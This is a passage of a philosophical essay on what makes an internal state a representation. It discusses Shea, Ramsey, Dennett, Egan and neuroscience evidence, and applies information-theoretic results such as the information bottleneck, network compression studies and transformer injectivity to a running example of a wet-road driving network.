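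Shea's main example of a structural representation comes from the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. It contains *place cells*, each of which fires most when the rat is in a particular place and so acts as a detector for that place. Place cells for neighbouring locations also tend to activate one another, and they can fire in sequence while the rat is standing still. Shea argues that if the rat's brain uses these sequences to choose a short route, it relies on a match between the links among the cells and the distances among the places. The firing of a single cell when the rat arrives somewhere does not involve that match. So the same cells can represent in one way when they detect the rat's location and in another when they help it to plan.

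Shea can accept detectors without accepting the firing pin. A gun does one thing in response to one input, and if the trigger sticks or the cartridge is damp, it has no other way of firing. It therefore doesn't produce its outcome robustly, so it has no task function and the question of what its parts represent doesn't arise. But robustness is a matter of degree. A thermostat is designed to keep a room at the same temperature through changes in the weather. Shea's theory seems to imply that the curved metal strip inside it represents the temperature, whereas Ramsey would call the strip a switch. Shea's verdict is defensible, because the strip can be wrong, for example when a lamp stands next to it, and its error explains why the room gets cold. But the verdict makes representation common among quite simple machines.

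His account has an advantage over an appeal to function alone because it explains what the content contributes. We can explain how the rat reached the food by describing only its neurons, but that description would not tell us why the same internal process succeeds in one maze and fails in another. To explain that, we need the relation between the rat's internal states and the maze's layout.

### Causal mediators

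*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of evidence that neuroscientists rely on when they call a state a representation. In the paper's example, a person looks at apples and decides whether to eat them, while scientists look for a neural response *r* that represents ripeness, *s*.

The response is *sensitive* if one can infer ripeness from it, and *specific* if ripeness accounts for most of its variation. Both measures use the mutual information *I*(*s*;*r*), which is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. If *H* stands for the total uncertainty about a variable, then

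sensitivity = *I*(*s*;*r*) / *H*(*s*), and specificity = *I*(*s*;*r*) / *H*(*r*).

Each runs from 0 to 1. The response is *invariant* if it stays the same for apples of the same ripeness, even when other features such as colour differ. This matters because, if all the ripe apples in an experiment are red, a response to redness will look like a response to ripeness. Finally, the response is *functional* if the brain uses the information in it.

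Pohl and colleagues say that correlations can't establish this last point, because a brain area might receive a copy of the signal and do nothing with it. The best evidence comes from changing the response directly. In a 1990 experiment, Salzman, Britten and Newsome electrically stimulated cells in monkeys' visual cortex that respond to motion in a particular direction. The monkeys' reports of which way things were moving then shifted towards the direction those cells respond to most strongly.

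John Krakauer and William Ramsey criticize this approach in a paper for the collection that Sprevak and Fallon introduce. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Krakauer and Ramsey argue that Pohl and colleagues overstate what neuroscientists gain by positing representations. They think neuroscientists could explain and predict just as much with *causal mediators*, states that carry an influence from a stimulus to a response without representing anything. They want a higher standard of evidence for representation, based, for example, on how higher-level computations use the state.

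The monkey experiment illustrates their point. If the stimulated cells were only a link in a chain from the eye to the monkey's response, stimulating them would change the response in the same way. The firing pin would also pass all four tests. Its position reveals whether someone has pulled the trigger, almost nothing else moves it, the colour of the gun doesn't affect it, and holding it still prevents the shot. Pohl and colleagues can fairly reply that they set out to organize the evidence that neuroscientists use, not to define representation for every physical system. But the four measures alone can't show whether a cell represents something or only relays a signal.

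Kenneth Aizawa, in the same collection, suggests that authors such as Pohl and colleagues ignore another important source of evidence. Scientists often posit unobserved states because they would best explain an animal's behaviour, without first finding a cell that correlates with anything. The point about evidence is sound, but Krakauer and Ramsey can ask again whether the unobserved state must be a representation or a mediator would explain the behaviour equally well.

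The two sides may be closer than they seem. Pohl and colleagues describe a functional response as one that makes information available to other cognitive processes, and producing a movement is only one of these. Suppose an animal can use the same state to choose a direction, compare what it sees now with what it saw a minute ago, and plan a movement. Describing that state as a link in a chain leaves out that all these uses depend on the same fact about the world. The more varied the uses, the harder it is for a mediator explanation to omit that fact.

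Ward proposes a related test for states that direct behaviour, such as motor commands. In her view, the firing of a nerve cell that makes a muscle contract is only a trigger, because it reliably produces one behaviour. A directive state is a representation if it helps to bring about an outcome through different behaviours in different circumstances, as an intention to reach the door might lead someone to walk, climb over a chair or ask another person to move. She reports near agreement that a representation stands in for something else, but no settled view of what standing in requires. Both her test and Shea's require a flexible link between the state and the result.

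### Verdicts on the driving network

These authors agree that the idle unit does not stand in for anything, because the network's operations never depend on it. This is true even though the idle unit has the same sensitivity and specificity as the working unit. If half of the pictures show wet roads, the road's condition and the idle unit's activation each have 1 bit of uncertainty, and the mutual information between them is about 0.71 bits. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore both about 0.71.

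Under Shea's theory, the raw camera image can represent something, but not that the road is wet. Later layers use each number as a measure of the light from one direction and compute the wetness from the pattern. If they also compare neighbouring numbers, they exploit a match between positions in the image and directions in the scene. The image might then be a structural representation of where the light came from. But it fails Gładziejewski's third condition, because the network has an image only while the camera supplies one.

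Ramsey and Shea disagree about the working unit. As described so far, it is a detector, and Ramsey would call it a relay between the camera and the brakes. For Shea, it represents a wet road. The network brakes suitably across many roads and kinds of weather, training stabilized that outcome, and the unit's correlation with wetness helps explain that success. If the task is to stop safely, wetness is also the most direct explanation, since cars take longer to stop on wet tarmac. But training rewarded the network only for matching the recorded drivers. Shea can appeal to the designers' intention to make the car safe, but then the unit's content depends partly on that intention, and someone who insists on original intentionality will object.

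Details of the later layers could reduce the difference between the two. If a high activation always led to the same pressure on the brakes, it would be hard to see what the word "represents" added. If later layers combine the activation with the car's speed and the curve ahead, so that wetness affects steering in one place and braking in another, the case for calling it a representation is stronger. A different network might store a model of the next hundred metres of road, in which relations among activations match relations among stretches of road, and test several speeds on the model before choosing one. That network would meet Ramsey's challenge too.

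Ramsey's job description concerns what a state does in the system it now belongs to, so he has no reason to treat the accidental copy differently from the working unit. Shea does, because at first nothing has stabilized the copy's braking and nobody designed it. He says the same of Swampman at the moment the lightning strikes. But he thinks such a creature would soon acquire task functions, since its behaviour would begin to keep it alive and it would learn from the results. The copy can't learn if its weights stay fixed, so it could acquire task functions only if its behaviour helped it persist. Shea mainly has living things in mind here, but braking early on wet roads does help keep a car from being wrecked. If that counts, the copy's slowing for dark asphalt would not be a mistake on its first drive but could be one a year later.

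## The view that representation is attributed, not found

Ramsey and Shea disagree about the working unit, but both think there is a fact about whether it represents a wet road. Other philosophers hold that once we know what a state does, what it correlates with and how the whole system behaves, there is nothing further to discover about whether it represents something. They think people attribute content to a system because this helps them predict or explain what it does. Daniel Dennett developed this idea for agents such as people, animals and chess computers, and Frances Egan has a version for the states cognitive scientists study inside a brain.

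### The intentional stance

Dennett describes three ways a player could predict a chess computer's next move. The *physical stance* is to calculate the move from the state of every circuit and the laws of physics, which would take far too long. The *design stance* is to work through the computer's program, assuming the machine works as its designers intended, but the player has probably never seen the program. The *intentional stance* is much easier. The player treats the computer as an agent that knows the rules, sees the board and wants to win, and so expects it to capture an undefended queen.

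Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably in a wide range of situations. He sees no deeper question about whether it *really* has them, so he denies that there is any original intentionality. Someone using the strategy starts by attributing the beliefs that a rational agent in the system's position ought to have. Most of these will be true, but some can be false where something has misled the system.

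The obvious worry is that anything would then have beliefs. Dennett's example is a lectern, which we could describe as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we could already predict that without it. He does accept a thermostat as a minimal case of something with beliefs.

Dennett also denies that beliefs exist only in an observer's interpretation. In his essay "True Believers", he imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. A woman's husband phones to say that he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to buy some wine. Any human who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. A Martian would have to calculate the movements of an enormous number of particles to predict the same thing, and the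 human's success would look like magic to it. Dennett concludes that human behaviour contains a real pattern, which the Martians miss if they use only physics.

Ned Block raised a harder objection by describing a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. From the intentional stance, we could predict its replies as well as we predict a person's, but the machine only looks them up. Dennett answers that nobody could build it. If there were just ten possible remarks at each turn, a conversation of a hundred turns could go in 10¹⁰⁰ ways, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to expect any real system that behaves so flexibly to have a complex internal organisation. But his answer makes internal organisation relevant to whether something has beliefs, and his definition mentions only behaviour.

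Since a rational agent's beliefs mostly fit together, someone taking the intentional stance attributes them as a set. Sprevak and Fallon report that Shea thinks realists, who usually ascribe representations one at a time, might learn from this. If a system is an agent, he argues, something in it has to keep its representations coherent. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea (2026) adds that engineers who want to build AI agents will need to provide for this coherence through the system's architecture or training.

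### Egan's intentional gloss

Egan is a realist about vehicles. She thinks brains contain physical structures that compute mathematical functions, and that scientists can discover which ones. But she denies that these structures also stand in a special relation to the things they are about.

Her best-known example comes from David Marr's theory of vision. Marr proposed that early visual cells smooth the image and then compute how quickly the *change* in brightness is itself changing from place to place. (The mathematical name for this is the Laplacian of a Gaussian.) A simplified version in one dimension takes each brightness value *b*ᵢ along a line and computes

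*b*ᵢ₋₁ − 2*b*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ₊₁.

If the brightness values are 10, 10, 12, 18, 20 and 20, the results for the middle four are 2, 4, −4 and −2. The sign changes between 12 and 18, where the brightness rises fastest. Such places often lie on the boundary of an object, so scientists call the cells edge detectors.

For Egan, "edge" belongs to an *intentional gloss*, a description that connects the computation with what the scientist wanted to explain, in this case how people see objects. If the same cells belonged to an animal in a place where sharp changes in brightness nearly always came from shadows, a scientist might call them shadow detectors, although they would be computing the same function. As Heemskerk (2025) explains in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Egan argues that content could belong to the scientific theory itself only if it were part of what makes a state the state it is, and if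 some natural relation fixed it. Egan thinks that neither condition holds, because the mathematical function identifies the state and the scientist chooses the content from the many things that correlate with it. A response to faces, for example, also correlates with face-like shapes and with two dots above a curved line. "Face" is the most helpful choice for readers interested in how people recognise each other.

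In her view, the theory itself consists of the function, the mechanism that computes it, and the facts about what the internal states normally correlate with. She says these are enough to explain failures as well as successes. When a painted doorway fools someone, the edge detectors have computed the right function, but the changes in brightness on that wall don't mark the boundaries of objects as they usually do. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, quote her conclusion that a computational theory's "commitment to meaning and intentionality is merely apparent". If she is right, such a theory can be complete even if philosophers haven't found out what aboutness consists in.

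### Whether content explains anything

Ramsey replied that a state's function can also change with its surroundings, so such changes do not disqualify content. Heemskerk agrees that cells moved to another part of the brain might adapt to their new inputs and compute something else. Egan answers that a change of function makes a difference to the system. If someone's visual cells stopped sharpening gradual changes in brightness, that person would keep bumping into things, whereas changing "edge" to "shadow" in a scientist's description affects nobody's behaviour.

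Heemskerk accepts this as a fair test and argues that content sometimes passes it. His example is a 2017 study by Le Chang and Doris Tsao, who recorded from cells in monkeys' brains that respond to faces. Each cell's firing changed steadily as a face varied along one dimension and stayed almost the same when the face varied in other ways. Heemskerk argues that the study identifies these states partly by their content, and that this content depends on which differences the monkey's brain can encode and decode, not on what the researchers find it helpful to say.

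Egan's best answer is that these facts are about correlations and computations, which her theory already includes, so calling them "content" adds nothing. But if the brain's own powers of discrimination rule out most of the candidates, much less depends on the scientist's interests than Egan suggests. The disagreement is then mainly about whether what remains should be called "content".

Mace and Roskies object to Egan's realism about vehicles. They point out that the brain is not already divided into vehicles. Researchers look for a signal that correlates with something they care about, such as the onset of a cue, and provisionally treat the signal as representing it. As they refine this idea, they may decide that the vehicle is the timing of the spikes rather than their rate, or a population of cells rather than a single cell. So Egan is a realist about structures that scientists identify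 only through their content, even though she says content is not part of the theory.

Egan could reply that scientists may need an idea to find something without that idea being part of what they find. Mace and Roskies concede that a finished theory might describe the brain in purely causal terms, but they consider it a verbal manoeuvre to leave out the practice that produced the theory. Teleosemanticists also separate how we discover something from what makes it so when they answer Egan's objection about the toad. Her reply is as good as theirs, but if she relies on the distinction here, she has to let them use it too.

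Neuroscientists seem not to have settled the matter. Luis Favela and Edouard Machery surveyed about 800 researchers, including neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers, and asked them to rate descriptions of imagined experiments on a seven-point scale. In an interview with Middlebrooks (2025), *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, Favela says that respondents tended to choose the middle of the scale when asked whether brain activity was about a face. Machery adds that neuroscientists were extremely unwilling to say that the brain *mis*represents anything. He infers that they do not distinguish representations from natural signs, such as smoke. Favela would like to drop the word "representation".

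Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa make the opposite recommendation in *‘Neuronal representation’ is not a defective concept*. They argue that the word is ambiguous because scientists don't yet know what a good explanation of perception or memory will look like. It might involve single cells, whole networks or something nobody has thought of, and a precise definition now could exclude the right answer. Their example is cells in the retina, which respond to pressure as well as light, so people see spots when they press on their closed eyes. Scientists say the cells represent light because the aim is to explain vision.

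Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa reject uses of the word "representation" that serve only social or professional ends. Scientists can make progress with a term they can't yet define, as chemists did with "acid" long before they could define it. So one reader's objection, that scientists who can't say what they are looking for won't recognise it when they find it, is too strong. But tolerating ambiguity is safe only while nobody draws conclusions that depend on one particular meaning, such as that a system with representations must have beliefs.

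### "Representation" in machine learning

In machine learning, the word usually refers to internal encodings that support learning and generalization, according to *The Concept of Representation in ML*. A simple case shows why such encodings are useful. Suppose that points inside a circle belong to one class and points outside it to another. If each point has coordinates *x* and *y*, no straight line separates the classes. But if a network computes

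*r* = *x*² + *y*²,

a single threshold on *r* is enough. An engineer would call *r* a better representation of the data than the original coordinates, because it makes the next step easier. Nothing in this usage requires *r* to be about anything outside the network, or to be capable of being false.

By this standard, researchers can compare two networks' representations by checking whether both networks place the same inputs close together. *The Concept of Representation in ML* examines the claim that different models' representations are converging because reality has a single underlying structure. It argues that such claims shift from the engineering sense of "representation" towards the mental sense.

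Nina Poth and Annika Schuster make a more general case in *Mental, scientific, and artificial representations* (2026). According to Sprevak and Fallon, they argue that AI researchers' concept of representation differs fundamentally from those used in cognitive science and scientific modelling in content, the ability to misrepresent, and use. A psychologist who says that a rat represents its maze means that some state of the rat is about the maze, and a physicist's model of a pendulum is about pendulums. The rat's state and the model can both be wrong, as when the model ignores friction. In the circle example, the number *r* can only be more or less useful for sorting the points. Physicists reason with their model, whereas the later layers of a network use *r*, and no person needs to know that it exists.

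Russell Poldrack's 2020 argument that the representations researchers identify in both brains and artificial networks are legitimate representations in the philosophical sense seems incompatible with this, but two concepts can differ and still apply to some of the same things. A state that engineers call a representation because it is useful might also be about something, though this has to be shown separately for each state. *Representation in large language models* (2025) suggests how, by requiring a state to carry information that the system can exploit and to play a causal part in robust behaviour related to the feature in question. The paper describes this standard as far more substantial than the notion implicit in machine learning practice.

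### Kieval on networks as scientific models

In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval concludes that even a network that has learned useful encodings may fail to represent anything for the scientists who use it. He asks whether scientists can reason about the world by reasoning about the model, which philosophers call *surrogative inference*. In a simple statistical model of house prices, one number gives the effect of an extra square metre, so an economist can use that number to reason about houses. A deep network may have millions of weights, and none of them need correspond to anything about a house. Scientists can apply the network's prediction to the world, but they have no agreed way of interpreting the steps that produced it.

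Kieval says that probes and interventions don't remove this difficulty, because they are meant to explain the network. They may show that it uses information about some feature of the world, but that doesn't necessarily give scientists a model they can reason with. He therefore concludes that these networks do not represent, according to theories that require scientists to map parts of a model onto parts of its target.

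*Deflationary* theories of scientific representation require only that scientists be justified in using a model to draw conclusions about the world, which is called surrogative inference. The model doesn't need any special relation to the world. Kieval argues that a network's accuracy isn't enough to meet this requirement, because the idea of surrogative inference becomes trivial if any successful prediction counts.

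Kieval's solution is to look at how scientists build the network. If they use what they know about their subject to limit what the network can learn, they have some reason to think that its internal encodings track real structure and will keep working on new cases. For example, chemists know that rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, so they can design a network whose energy prediction cannot change when the molecule is rotated. He thinks that such constraints can make a network a scientific representation, but that applying a standard design to whatever data are available does not.

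This is plausible as an account of when scientists may trust a model, but it has an odd consequence if we apply it to states inside the network. A standard network might learn from examples to ignore the molecule's orientation and compute exactly what the specially designed one does. Chemists would have less reason to rely on it, but its states would seem to be no less about molecules. Kieval's argument therefore leaves open whether a network's states represent anything for the network itself. He says that the network, not the scientist, is the user of the encodings it learns.

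### Starting from behaviour

Some researchers hope to show that a language model has beliefs by finding the right states inside it. They typically list features of beliefs, such as being mostly accurate, fitting together and guiding behaviour, and then look for activations that have them. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that this method is too fragile.

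One of their worries is that a probe finds what the researcher trained it to find. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones might instead be responding to whether experts widely believe them, since the two properties coincide in most collections of test sentences. This is a practical version of Fodor's disjunction problem.

Friedman and Duede's main argument depends on the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and *accepting* it. For the length of a trial, a barrister may accept that her client is innocent, and plan what she says in court accordingly, without believing it. Her acceptance guides her behaviour and has to be fairly coherent, so it has many of the features on the list. We can tell it apart from belief by how she acts outside court, where she may, for instance, refuse to lend the client money. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much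 the same across settings, while acceptances vary with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede doubt that existing probes can detect this difference, and propose testing models in many different settings before deciding what kind of internal states they have.

Their opponents can reasonably reply that we have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but perfect access to what happens inside them. Friedman and Duede quote Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein making this point. Developers also train chatbots to produce text like that of people who have beliefs, so such text is weak evidence that a chatbot has beliefs. But Friedman and Duede do not want to abandon internal methods, and researchers can use each kind of evidence to check the other. If a model's answers changed whenever the stakes did, researchers could look for the activations responsible and alter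 them. Friedman and Duede's argument is about how to find out whether a model has beliefs, so unlike Dennett, they need not say that having a belief consists in behaving in a certain way.

### Wet roads and dark asphalt again

Dennett's strategy applies to the whole car before it applies to any of its parts. Another driver who treated the car as believing that the road is wet and wanting to stop in time would correctly predict that it will brake early. If the road were dry but the asphalt dark, the driver would attribute a false belief to the car. But the rule "it brakes early when the road looks wet" predicts the braking just as well in both cases, so talk of beliefs adds little here. It would add more if the car also chose a drier route and warned the cars behind.

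The working unit, unlike the idle one, helps produce the behaviour that makes the attribution useful. The camera image is evidence for the belief, not a belief itself. The accidental copy behaves exactly like the trained network, so on the predictive test it has the same beliefs from its first drive. This is hard to reconcile with Dennett's remark that a vending machine's response to the first balboa would have meant nothing if the machine had reached Panama by coincidence. He could say that meaning begins at no exact moment, but then his test must depend partly on history or use as well as present behaviour.

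For Egan, the facts about all four cases consist of the weights, the functions they compute and the correlations with the road. The idle unit plays no part in computing the command to the brakes, so it is not a vehicle in an explanation of braking. An engineer studying accidents might gloss the working unit as "wet road", and one studying the camera might prefer "streaks of reflected light". Either gloss would suit the accidental copy just as well. In the engineering sense, though, the idle unit is as good a representation as the working unit, because another program could use it just as easily to find out whether the road is wet.

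The question about AI still has substance on this view, because whether the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour is a matter of fact, and so is what its states compute. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, argues that philosophers can study what the notion of representation enables scientists to do without first deciding what property it names. Whether a language model represents Paris then depends partly on what we want to predict or explain. Some answers will still be wrong, just as it is wrong to navigate Brussels with a map of Lisbon. Ruyant uses this example in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* to show that a user's intentions alone don't settle what a map represents.

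The view still faces a regress of interpreters, because if all content were a gloss, the scientist's own thoughts would need a gloss too. Dennett has less trouble with this, because a system can be predictable in the way he describes even if nobody predicts it. Egan could also say that the scientist's brain works as it does whether or not anyone interprets it. But that wouldn't explain how one gloss can be more accurate than another, which she needs to explain if scientists are to learn anything from glosses.

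## Whether discarding information is enough to make a representation

Bergson thought that a present thing becomes a represented one by losing something. Information theory offers a way to test this, because it measures how much we can learn about one thing from another without considering what either means. Claude Shannon deliberately left meaning out when he founded the theory in 1948 to study the transmission of messages.

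### What processing cannot add

The *entropy* of a variable *X* measures how uncertain someone is about its value before finding out:

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of the value *x* and the sum runs over all the possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one out. In these terms, the mutual information between *X* and another variable *T* is

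*I*(*X*;*T*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*T*).

Here *H*(*X*|*T*) is the uncertainty about *X* that remains, on average, for someone who knows *T*.

In the driving network, let *Y* be whether the road is wet, *X* the camera image, and *T* an activation that the network computes from the image alone. Then

*I*(*T*;*Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*).

*To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, calls this the *data processing inequality*. Anyone who has the image can compute the activation from it, so the activation can't carry more information about the road than the image does. The working unit carries about 0.71 bits about wetness, so the image must carry at least that much.

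In this sense Bergson was right that processing adds nothing. The network's weights reflect thousands of other roads, but after training they are the same whether this road is wet or dry. An activation could exceed the limit only if the network had another source, such as a rain sensor. But the inequality limits only the amount of information. Processing can still make information much easier to use, as when a network replaces two coordinates with a single number that separates two classes.

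### Eight street scenes

Suppose there are eight equally likely street scenes, one for each combination of wet or dry, bright or dark, and crowded or empty. A full copy records all three features, while a wetness filter and a brightness filter record one each.

| State | Bits about the whole scene | Bits about wetness |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 3 | 1 |
| Wetness filter | 1 | 1 |
| Brightness filter | 1 | 0 |

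The two filters discard the same amount of information, but only one is useful for deciding when to brake. Eight scenes can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, and each division yields a state that keeps exactly 1 bit. Most of these divisions match no feature that anyone has a word for. For example, one division groups together the scenes that are wet or bright but not both, and the resulting state carries no information about either feature on its own.

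A defender of Bergson might answer that a state is about whatever survives the filtering, so the wetness filter's state is about wetness. This answer works only because the imaginary filter is perfect. The working unit also responds to some dark, dry asphalt, so what survives its filtering is a mixture of wetness and darkness, and the disjunction problem returns. Mutual information doesn't solve this problem, because it can be the same for a reliable signal and a reliably reversed one. A unit that was high for 5 of every 100 wet roads and 95 of every 100 dry ones would also carry 0.71 bits about wetness.

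So discarding information does not by itself determine what a state is about. We need some reason to say that the state is about wetness before we can call its response to dark asphalt an error.

### Where relevance comes from

In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) tried to bring relevance into information theory. They pointed out that summarizing the relevant part of a signal is not a well-posed problem until someone defines "relevant". A transcript of a speech has far lower entropy than the sound wave and keeps the words, but it loses the speaker's voice. It is a good summary if the listener wants to know what the speaker said, but not if the listener wants to know who was speaking.

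Their solution is to name a second variable, *Y*, and look for the state *T* that minimizes

*I*(*X*;*T*) − *β* *I*(*T*;*Y*).

The first term penalizes keeping detail about *X*, and the second rewards keeping information about *Y*. The number *β* sets how much the reward counts. If *β* is zero, the best policy is to treat every input alike, and as *β* grows, the best policy keeps more detail.

In the street example, let *Y* be wetness and *β* be 2. The full copy scores 3 − 2 = 1, the wetness filter 1 − 2 = −1, and the brightness filter 1 − 0 = 1. A state that never changes scores 0. The lowest score is best, so the wetness filter ranks first. If *Y* is brightness instead, the two filters swap scores and the brightness filter ranks first, although the scenes and the formula are the same.

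Tishby and colleagues present their method as an improvement on *rate distortion theory*, an older approach in which the user must specify in advance how bad each kind of error is. They say that making this choice arbitrarily amounts to selecting features arbitrarily. Their method instead calculates how bad an error is from the joint probabilities of *X* and *Y*. This is a real advance, but the user still has to supply *Y*. They acknowledge this and say that the choice of *Y* determines which features are relevant.

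Bergson in effect bases *Y* on the needs of a living body that can choose its response, while a teleosemanticist bases it on what selection favoured. Either may be a good answer, but neither follows from the fact that information is discarded.

### Dretske on losing information

Discarding information might still be necessary for representation. Dretske argued for a version of this in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. A photograph of a cup of coffee shows that there is coffee in the cup, but also how full the cup is and what shape it has. The sentence "There is coffee in the cup" conveys only the first fact. Dretske said that the photograph carries this fact in *analog* form and the sentence carries it in *digital* form. (Engineers use these words differently; a photograph on a computer would still be analog in his sense.) He thought that the senses deliver information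 in analog form, and that a creature classifies what it perceives by converting some of this information to digital form and dropping the rest.

His reason is that classifying things means treating different things as the same. The full copy of the street is in a different state for each of the eight scenes, so no single state corresponds to "wet". The wetness filter is in the same state for all four wet scenes, which is possible only because it has lost the differences among them.

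This is persuasive, but the state as a whole need not lose information. Suppose the full copy consists of three switches, one for each feature, and only the wetness switch is wired to the brakes. Together the switches keep all the information, yet the car brakes the same way in all four wet scenes. Dretske's argument requires a loss somewhere between the scene and the response, and that loss can occur in the response itself.

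Discarding information is not enough for classifying in any sense that involves being about something. A pane of red glass blocks other colors of light, and a shadow keeps a person's outline but loses their face, yet neither is about anything. People can use a post's shadow to tell the time once somebody paints hours on the ground around it, but the painting doesn't change how much information the shadow loses.

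A gardener's sieve is a harder case, because the information it discards is irrelevant to its purpose. It was made to treat all small stones alike and all large stones alike, whatever their colour or weight. A torn sieve that lets large stones through is a bad sieve, but nobody would say that it has misjudged their size. A defender of filtering could object that a sieve produces sorted stones, not a state that stands for their size. That is correct, but it concedes that discarding information is not enough, because a representation must also stand for something. Dretske himself did not think it was enough, and he also gave learning a part in turning information into representation.

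### Whether networks compress their inputs

If filtering were at least part of what makes a representation, we would expect trained networks to do it. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby claimed to have observed this in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). They reported that a network's layers first rapidly gain information about the correct answer, then slowly lose information about the input during a much longer phase called *compression*. They attributed the loss to the randomness of training, which adjusts the weights using small random batches of examples, and they linked compression to success on new examples.

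In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment on a small network with 4,096 equally likely inputs. They found the same two phases, but traced the second to the fixed function that each unit applies to its sum. In the original network this was tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. As training makes the weights larger, most activations pile up near the two ends of that range. The information estimate relied on sorting activations into 30 equal bins, so once nearly all of a unit's activations fall in the two end bins, the unit seems to carry only about 1 bit. When they switched to a more common function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the estimated information about the input rose throughout training.

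Networks compressed just as much when trained on all the examples at every step, so random batches could not be the cause of the compression. Compression also did not reliably improve performance on new examples, since some networks did well without compressing and others compressed but did badly.

The most general objection is that the bins are part of the measurement, not the network. If an input can vary continuously and the network adds no noise, an activation computed from it generally carries infinite information about it. Any finite figure therefore depends on how wide the researcher makes the bins.

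One of their results fits Bergson's view better. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the network's information about that part fell during training, even while its information about the input as a whole increased. A network can therefore filter out what is irrelevant without compressing its input overall.

### Different prompts, different states

Language models seem to discard even less. Most are *transformers*, networks that compute a list of activations for each token of the text at every layer, drawing on the lists of earlier tokens. The last token's list matters most because the model uses it to predict what comes next. Many operations inside a transformer can give the same result for different inputs, so researchers often assumed that different texts could produce the same list.

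In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that transformers are almost always *injective*, meaning that different prompts always produce different final lists of numbers. Their theorem covers transformers built from suitably smooth functions, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length. If the starting weights are drawn at random from a continuous range and the model is trained by the usual method for any finite number of steps, it is injective with probability 1.

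Suppose a single unit computes a total for each of the eight street scenes by adding 0.31 if the scene is wet, 0.87 if it is bright and 0.44 if it is crowded. The eight totals are 0, 0.31, 0.44, 0.75, 0.87, 1.18, 1.31 and 1.62. Because they are all different, the total keeps all 3 bits, although nobody chose the weights for that purpose. Two scenes would share a total only if the weights happened to satisfy an exact equation, for instance if the weight for "bright" equaled the sum of the other two.

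The proof extends this idea to a whole transformer. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final lists is a smooth function of the weights that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by describing one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different lists. Because there are finitely many prompts, the set of weights that merge at least one pair also has zero volume, and random starting weights almost surely fall outside it. A training step can stretch or bend the space of possible weights, but it can't squash a region that has volume into that set.

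They also looked for exceptions in existing models. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, no two gave the same list in any of the six models at any layer. They then took the ten prompts whose lists were closest together, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no match. They also wrote a program that recovers a prompt from the lists for every position at one layer. It tries candidates for the first token until one gives the right list, then does the same for each token after it. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each exactly from GPT-2 Small, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Recovering a prompt from the last list alone is possible in principle, but they don't provide an efficient method.

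The result applies only to distinct pieces of text, not to everything a transformer could receive. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not invertible for arbitrary numerical inputs, only for the kind they normally get. The proof also treats weights and activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no matching lists of activations after rounding each activation to 8 bits, but a small number after rounding to 4 bits. For ordinary language models, then, it is reasonable to believe that the last list of activations almost always identifies the whole prompt.

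*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof to the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens, so two different prompts almost never lead to exactly the same probabilities. The information that distinguishes the prompts is certain to be lost only when a program picks one token.

### Forgetting without losing anything

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, argue that training a language model is a form of lossy compression, like turning a recording into an MP3 by dropping the frequencies that people can't hear. They studied OLMo2 7B, a seven-billion-weight model whose developers published versions from different stages of training. The model's information about the text that follows (*Y*) rose at first. Later, at about the time its prediction error began to level off, its information about the text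 so far (*X*) started to fall. A larger model in the same family behaved similarly, but one with a billion weights never compressed much. Across 47 models, those that kept more information about *Y* for each bit about *X* tended to score higher on standard tests, with a correlation of 0.52.

"Lossless" and "lossy" are compatible descriptions here because the two groups measured different things. Nikolaou and colleagues asked whether two lists of activations differ at all. Conklin and colleagues ignored the size of each list, compared its direction with a set of random directions, and recorded roughly which of these it pointed towards. For the single unit with eight totals, rounding to the nearest whole number gives 0 for three scenes, 1 for four and 2 for one. The rounded totals have an entropy of only about 1.41 bits, while the exact totals still have 3. Training could bring the totals for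 some scenes closer together, which would further lower the entropy of the rounded totals, without making any two exact totals equal.

The second study also doesn't measure information about the whole prompt. Most long stretches of text occur only once, so Conklin and colleagues estimated how much information the activations carry about the current token or, at most, the last four tokens. This estimate can fall because the model distinguishes more contexts. If "bank" comes to produce very different activations in texts about rivers and texts about money, the estimated information about the word itself goes down. In larger models, a smaller share of the information was about single tokens and a larger share was about context.

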